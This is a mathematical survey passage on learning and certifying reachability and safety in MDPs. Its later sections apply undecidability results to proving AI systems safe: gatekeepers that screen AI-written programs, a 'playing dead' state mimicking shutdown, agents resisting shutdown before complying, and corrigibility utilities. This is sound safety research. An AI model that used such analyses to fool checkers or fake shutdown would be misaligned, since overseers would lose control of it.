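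The search for a barrier can also fail because of the form chosen for the function. On the walk that steps up with probability 0.6, no polynomial gives a useful barrier. A non-constant polynomial that is never negative eventually increases with $n$, so it rises on average as the walk drifts upwards. Only constants remain, and since $B(0)$ must be at least 1, they give the trivial bound 1, so a solver that tries polynomials of higher and higher degree will never find a better one. The true chance of hitting 0 from 100 is about $2.5\cdot10^{-18}$.

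### Evidence from successful runs

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a tester can still run the policy many times. A policy that fails with probability $f$ succeeds in all of 1,000 independent runs with probability $(1-f)^{1000}$, which is about 5% for $f=0.003$. So if all 1,000 runs succeed, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. In general, $n$ runs without a failure give a bound of about $3/n$, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million runs, and no finite number of runs gives a bound of 0.

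Test runs of a policy are better evidence that it reaches a goal than that it stays safe. A run that reaches the goal has succeeded, whatever happens later, and the tester can cautiously count every run that has not reached it by some cut-off as a failure. A run that has been safe for a million steps may still fail at the next one, so runs alone cannot bound the risk over unlimited time.

No fixed number of test runs can settle whether a policy reaches its goal with probability 1. Suppose that a policy always takes the robot to the goal in one system, but in another it does so with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise leads into a trap. The probability that $N$ runs in the second system all reach the goal, as they would in the first, is $(1-\eta)^N$. For any $N$, this probability exceeds 0.99 if $\eta$ is small enough.

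The success rates of these two systems differ by only $\eta$, but a rare transition can matter much more if the agent can keep trying. For example, a robot might enter one of two rooms whose doors lock behind it. In one room, each press of a button opens an exit with probability $\eta$. In the other, the button does nothing. A robot that keeps pressing the button escapes the first room with probability 1 but never escapes the second. An algorithm that has to choose a room can only guess until a press has opened an exit in some test run.

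Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, recall that Alur and colleagues and a second group, Yang, Littman and Carbin, proved theorems about such difficulties in 2022. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP and the desired accuracy and confidence. The theorems show that no PAC algorithm exists for reachability without further information. According to Akshay and colleagues, PAC learning is possible exactly for those properties in linear temporal logic, a standard language for such goals, that are always settled within a fixed number of steps. With a deadline of $N$ steps, a transition of probability $\eta$ changes the success rate by at most about $N\eta$, so an algorithm can ignore very rare transitions.

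Alur and colleagues also proved that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards always preserves the best policy. Suppose the robot below the platform earns $\gamma^k$ for arriving after $k$ steps. With $\gamma=0.8$, the ramp earns 0.72 on average and the stairs about 0.67, although only the stairs lead to the platform with probability 1. The discount needed to make the stairs better depends on the probability that each attempt at them succeeds, which the learner does not know. If that probability is 0.5, $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.89, but if it is 0.001, $\gamma$ must exceed 0.99988.

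Unlike undecidability, these limits come from missing data. They apply to systems with three or four states, even if the learner has unlimited computing power. If the probabilities were known, a graph search would quickly settle almost-sure reachability in such systems. Every transition of a two-counter machine is known exactly, but no algorithm can always work out where the transitions lead.

### What a known minimum probability adds

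Akshay and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn a correct ranking supermartingale for a fixed policy, or check a proposed one, from a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP and the desired confidence. In a simple version of their example, the system waits in a state that it leaves for the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The policy succeeds with probability 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$, but until the system first leaves, samples can't distinguish this state from one it can never leave. A 95% chance of seeing it leave requires about 3,000 samples if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and about 3 million if it is one in a million, though the MDP is the same size.

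The example proves the claim about checking but not the one about learning. The function that is 1 at the waiting state and 0 at the goal is a valid certificate for every positive $\varepsilon$, so an algorithm could output it without any data. An example with two waiting states, $a$ and $b$, proves the claim about learning. In one system, $b$ occasionally leads to $a$ and $a$ to the goal, so $V$ must be larger at $b$ than at $a$. In the other, $a$ occasionally leads to $b$ and $b$ to the goal, so $V$ must be larger at $a$. The two systems produce the same data until the first rare transition, and no function is valid for both.

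Sampling is more informative if the tester knows a number $p_{\min}>0$ such that every possible transition has at least this probability. If $p_{\min}=0.01$, for example, 459 samples from a state have less than a 1% chance of missing any given possible transition from that state.

Akshay and colleagues then estimate all the transition probabilities and let $V$ be the expected number of steps to the goal in the estimated model. In that model, $V$ falls by exactly 1 per step on average. If $B$ is the largest value of $V$ and $\eta$ is the total error in the probabilities, the expected next value is off by at most $B\eta$, so in the real system $V$ falls by at least $1-B\eta$ per step on average. The table shows four of their seven tests, in which they slightly changed the probabilities of a model and checked whether its certificate was still valid.

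| System | $B$ | Guaranteed fall | Actual smallest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Cycle, forward probability 0.1 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Cycle, forward probability 0.01 | 200 | none | 0.500 |
| 100 states with a rare transition | 10,667 | none | 0.958 |

The certificate stayed valid in all seven tests, although the theory guaranteed this in only four.

The number of samples in their theorem grows exponentially with $D$, the largest number of steps on a shortest path to the goal. They leave open whether this growth is necessary, but it can be avoided if the tester can start the system in any state and accepts a cruder certificate. One such certificate is a function $V$ that depends only on a state's distance from the goal and increases by $p_{\min}^{-(D-d)}$ from distance $d-1$ to $d$. With $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $D=3$, the values at distances 1, 2 and 3 are 100,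 110 and 111. From distance 1, the system reaches the goal with probability at least 0.1, and otherwise $V$ rises by at most 11. On average, $V$ therefore falls by at least $0.1\cdot100-0.9\cdot11=0.1$, and the same calculation gives at least 0.1 at the other distances.

This certificate requires no probability estimates. The tester only has to see, from each state, one transition that leads closer to the goal. For 100 states and $p_{\min}=0.1$, 73 samples per state are enough to see all these transitions with 95% confidence. Once the tester has seen them, the certificate is certainly valid if $p_{\min}$ is correct and the list of states is complete.

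### Learning without a known minimum

When the minimum probability $p_{\min}$ is unknown, the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues guesses it in stages. In stage $k$, it assumes that $p_{\min}$ is at least $2^{-k}$, runs enough simulations to get within $2^{-k}$ of the best success rate with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$, and outputs a policy. If the true minimum is 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards.

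A finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the best success rate and the next best. Once $2^{-k}$ is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy is exactly optimal. The error probabilities $2^{-k}$ have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm errs at only finitely many stages. From some stage on, it therefore outputs only optimal policies. But the user can't tell when that stage has come, because it depends on the minimum and the gap, which are both unknown.

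In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) show that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy without estimating transition probabilities. Q-learning stores one number for each state-action pair. After every step, it moves that number towards the best number at the next state. The usual convergence proof relies on a discount factor below 1 to make each update shrink the error. Chang and Bansal remove the discount and show that the error still shrinks when weighted by the expected time until the run ends.

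The method works only if every run ends with probability 1, so the MDP must have no end components in which the agent could wait forever. Collapsing end components brings every MDP into this form, but in an unknown MDP the learner would first have to find those components. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the method stores on the order of 10,000 numbers, compared with 10 million for a full model. A variant that replays each run backwards converged on every benchmark, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

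### Error bands around a learned model

Conformal prediction puts error bands around the predictions of any model. Suppose a model predicts a robot's trajectory, and a tester measures the largest prediction error in each of 900 new runs. The largest error in one more run from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 901, so with probability at least 90% it is no larger than the 811th smallest of the original 900.

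Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, draw such bands around the trajectories of a learned model and check that they avoid the unsafe states for $K$ steps. If this succeeds for a fraction $v$ of $N$ random start states, they bound the probability of staying safe by

$$\Bigl(v-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac2\delta}\Bigr)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

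where $\alpha$ is the error rate of the bands and $\delta$ allows for an unlucky choice of start states. They use $N=2{,}000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, so the bound is at most 0.83, even when every check succeeds. For comparison, 2,000 safe runs of the real system would give about 99.85% over the same number of steps, with 95% confidence. Their theorem also assumes that the bands are reliable from every single start state, whereas standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average.

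The bands can also be used to improve the policy during training. Ma and colleagues tested this in seven settings, including driving, drone flight and a navigation task with 72 state variables. For balancing a pole on a cart, none of the five competing methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while theirs lasted at least 50. On some of the drone tasks, two competing methods also gave long safety guarantees, but the drones they trained had learned to barely move.

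## What do these results imply for proving AI systems safe?

Several authors have applied undecidability theorems to AI systems, and one has applied them to planning for humanity's long-term future. Each theorem concerns a whole class, such as all programs or all POMDPs, so it limits what a developer can prove about an AI system only if the developer has to handle every member of that class. The limit also depends on whether the developer needs exact answers and whether they can choose a design that comes with a proof.

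### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has any given non-trivial property that depends only on its outputs for each input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies to "never outputs a password" but not to "has at most 100 lines", which is easy to check.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Consider the property "never outputs a password", and let $H$ be a program that does output one. For any program $P$ and input $w$, build a program $Q$ that first runs $P$ on $w$ silently and then behaves like $H$. $Q$ outputs a password if $P$ halts on $w$, and outputs nothing if $P$ runs forever. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide halting. The same argument works for any other non-trivial property, with $H$ chosen so that exactly one of $H$ and a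 program that never outputs anything has the property.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar reduction to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI program would harm humans. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to alignment. The paper assumes there is already a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output given the input. A model is aligned if the judge approves all its outputs, and no algorithm can decide this for every model.

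One of their examples, whether a neural network ever reaches a certain internal state, does not fit the theorem. It is not a property of what the network computes, because two programs can produce the same outputs through different internal states. The question is also undecidable for arbitrary programs, but proving this requires a separate reduction.

### Choosing a system that has a proof

Melo and colleagues do not conclude that aligned AI is impossible. Their theorem covers arbitrary models, and developers can choose which models to build. They propose starting with components that have proven properties and combining them only by operations that preserve those properties. For example, a classifier can clip its confidence score to between 0 and 1. Averaging two such scores would be permitted because the result stays in that range, but adding them would not, because the sum can exceed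 1.

They also want every system to halt. A single pass through a neural network always halts, and if its input has $L$ bits, a computer can in principle check all $2^L$ inputs. For 1,000 characters of eight bits each, that is about $10^{2408}$ inputs. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never halt, so they add a step counter that eventually forces it into a final state.

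A guarantee that a system halts does not by itself make its alignment decidable. For example, a program could take an input $n$, run $P$ for $n$ steps, and misbehave if $P$ has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it misbehaves on some input exactly when $P$ halts. The argument of Melo and colleagues works because their inputs have a fixed size. Even then, halting only makes the question decidable, and they note that a system that halts may still be misaligned.

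*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (preprint, 2024) describes in words a utility function that penalises long operation. The published version adds the formula $U(t,s)=R(s)-C(t)$, where the cost $C(t)$ of running for time $t$ eventually exceeds every reward $R(s)$. This penalty is a weaker safeguard than the counter, which stops the agent whatever it is trying to do. The penalty works only if the agent actually maximises $U$, which is the kind of alignment that was in question.

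The judge is another weak point. If an agent's output is a program, the judge has to predict what that program will do after the agent has halted. By Rice's theorem, a judge that always gives an answer and never approves a harmful program must reject some harmless ones.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that receives programs from an AI system and may run one only if a computer can check the evidence for its safety. The table shows which kinds of claims such evidence can establish whenever they are true.

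| Rule | That a program breaks the rule | That a program obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a forbidden action | yes | no |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

A finite record of a program's run can show that it took a forbidden action, but not that it will never answer a request, because the answer may still come. A thousand answered requests also do not show that the program will answer the next one.

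For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the checker cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. A sound checker never supplies that certificate, so the program never takes that action. In his tests, the program was only about 940 characters longer than the checker.

A gatekeeper can refuse to run this program, since nobody needs it. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, for example, admits only extension programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can always decide correctly if some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse.

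A time limit of $T$ steps makes safety decidable, but checking it can still take a long time. A short program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that is always right must take roughly $T$ steps on some short programs, about as long as running them would take. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) contains a similar theorem. For any accurate system that answers in slightly fewer than $T$ steps, there is a program on which the system must answer "don't know", although people who trust the system have a short proof that the program does not halt within $T$ steps.

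Such programs seem to be rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. These rates may not hold for an AI system that writes programs to get past the gatekeeper.

### Do finite machines escape the theorem?

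In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that requiring machines to be finite and to halt only moves the difficulty to proving claims about all finite configurations of hardware and environment. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle any one finite configuration. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can confirm every true statement about what holds in all of them. His proof constructs, for each machine, a logical formula describing a complete halting run. Some finite configuration satisfies this formula exactly when the machine halts.

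Gumbau Mezquita argues that general AI needs a guarantee across all configurations because it may rewrite itself into any of them. Certifying one robot with fixed software does not require such a guarantee. Even a claim about a system of every size may be provable, since Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that works for every such claim.

Gumbau Mezquita's second theorem is about a rule that rewrites each program into a successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under mild conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

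This conclusion does not follow. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every input. Suppose the rule adds 1 to each answer that equals the program's answer to input 0, and makes the program run forever on all other inputs. The rule makes a program that repeats its input unsafe, so it meets the theorem's conditions. But a program that always answers 5 becomes one that always answers 6, then 7, and so on. This program never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe.

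A designer could likewise allow a rewrite only if it comes with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a supervisor able to verify a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would need its own supervisor. A proof checker is an exception, because it can be far simpler than whatever found the proof. Lean's checker, for example, confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, but could not have found it. Requiring a proof also rules out safe rewrites that nobody manages to prove safe.

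Questions about a single system can be undecidable if they range over its possible inputs. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026) argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. If an agent runs whatever program a user sends, no algorithm can tell for every message whether the agent will finish. But it may be easy to prove that the agent never deletes the user's files if the programs it runs have no access to them.

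### Comparing interventions on the long-term future

Longtermists give great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that people can affect the far future by influencing which persistent state the world ends up in, for example by reducing the risk of premature extinction. David Kinney objects in *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* that longtermism cannot guide action, because the probabilities it needs are too hard to compute. In a 2026 essay, E. G. Blee-Goldman argues that even someone who knew all the probabilities would have no general method for comparing interventions.

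The essay models the world as a POMDP and an intervention as a restriction on policies, such as a required first action. One intervention is better than another if the best policies it allows achieve a higher expected total reward. The argument then reduces a threshold question to such a comparison. Given a POMDP with value $V$, discount factor $\gamma$ and threshold $r$, add a new starting state with two actions:

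- **Enter** starts the original POMDP one step later, so it is worth $\gamma V$.
- **Safe** leads to a state that pays $r(1-\gamma)$ at every step forever, so it is worth $\gamma r$.

Entering is better exactly when $V>r$, so an algorithm that could compare any two interventions would decide whether $V>r$. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that this problem is undecidable.

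The reduction is correct, but it matters little with discounting. An algorithm can estimate discounted values to any accuracy, so if two interventions have different values, it can narrow its bounds on them until the bounds no longer overlap, then halt with the right answer. It runs forever only if the values are exactly equal, in which case the choice does not matter.

The amount of computation required remains a serious objection. If $\gamma=0.9999$ per year, a planner may have to look about 46,000 years ahead before the remaining rewards make up less than 1% of the possible total. The essay also cites a 2001 result by Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk that approximating the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, even with discounting.

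The essay's claim is much stronger without discounting, because no algorithm can even approximate the highest probability of reaching a good permanent state for every POMDP.

David Johnston objected that the world may be unstable only for a while and then settle into a stable state, which would make planning no harder than planning over a finite horizon. Blee-Goldman replied that an expected length of, say, ten years does not set a deadline, because the process stops when it reaches an absorbing state, and when that happens depends on the policy. Blee-Goldman granted that some problems have a finite horizon, such as deflecting a known asteroid.

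Who is right depends on whether any policy can keep the outcome open forever. Suppose none can, so every policy reaches a stable state with probability 1. In a POMDP with finitely many states, there is then a number $n$ such that, from every unstable state, every policy has some chance of reaching a stable state within $n$ steps. Otherwise some policy could avoid stable states for arbitrarily long, and therefore forever. The smallest of these chances is positive, so the probability that the outcome is still open shrinks geometrically. For example, if the outcome had at least a 5% chance of being settled each decade under every policy, that probability would fall below 1% after 900 years. Looking far enough ahead therefore gives the value to any accuracy, even though the stopping time depends on the policy.

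If some policy can prolong the instability indefinitely, Johnston's argument fails and the undecidability theorem may apply. Even then, the theorem covers POMDPs in general, not any particular comparison. Blee-Goldman mainly objects to using expected value as a public justification, and the essay asks longtermists to state which simplified model they rely on. Johnston pointed out that most realistic decisions involve hidden information, so the same demand would apply to many other arguments from expected value. When asked what could justify decisions better, Blee-Goldman did not know.

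### Shutdown as reaching a safe set

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that lets itself be shut down in testing will still do so in a slightly different environment. It defines safety as reaching a set of states that the agent cannot leave, such as being switched off.

Their first theorem concerns a finite MDP in which every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward reaches the safe set in at most $N$ steps on average. In any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal reaches it in at most $N+1$ steps on average. Two MDPs are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with similar rewards and prospects.

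The theorem also requires that no state outside the new safe set closely resemble one inside it. Gunter and colleagues show why with a state they call "playing dead", which looks almost like shutdown but which the agent can leave with a tiny probability at each step. In their example, every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state instead, so no policy can reach true shutdown. This change can be arbitrarily small by their measure of similarity. Tests in the old environment cannot rule out such a state in the new one.

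Their second theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a language model whose output probabilities change smoothly with its internal representation of the input. For small enough changes to the MDP, the probability of eventual shutdown falls by at most the size of the change times

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible but has not yet happened. It is close to 1 if the agent can run for a long time. With one shutdown state and $\lambda=0.9$, the factor is 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability by at most 0.011. With $\lambda=0.99$ the factor is 10,100, and the same change leaves no guarantee.

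These theorems concern one finite MDP and its neighbours, so the undecidability results do not apply to them. Gunter and colleagues suggest that MDPs probably suffice even when the agent cannot see the whole state, because an MDP can nearly reproduce any POMDP. But the exact translation uses beliefs as states, and the first theorem does not cover the usual case where there are infinitely many. A fixed policy with finite memory avoids this problem, because its memory and the hidden state together form a finite Markov chain.

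Eventual shutdown is also a weak form of safety, because an agent may resist for a long time first. Gunter and colleagues note that a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at every step would make any MDP "safe" for $N$ equal to one million.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to build acceptance of shutdown into the agent's goals. The agent can act, wait for human approval or switch itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five components, with much larger weights on deferring to humans and keeping the off switch working than on the task. In a single round, an agent that maximises this utility always waits for approval, even if it cannot see the whole state.

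The extension to many rounds is much weaker. Let $W$ be the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible utility. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed $2W\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, but the smallest margin is always below $W/4$, so the theorem applies only to agents with $\gamma$ below 1/9, which care very little about anything beyond the current round. At $\gamma=0.1$, the bound on the probability of failure also grows about tenfold with each extra round.

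Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one an attacker has modified, will ever violate these safety conditions. He states that, for a short fixed horizon, a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether the risk is exactly zero, but this is very unlikely to hold in general. Suppose an agent guesses a random solution to a puzzle and misbehaves only if the guess is right. Its risk is non-zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding this is NP-hard for many kinds of puzzle. Sampling can show that the risk is probably small, but it may miss a very rare failure.
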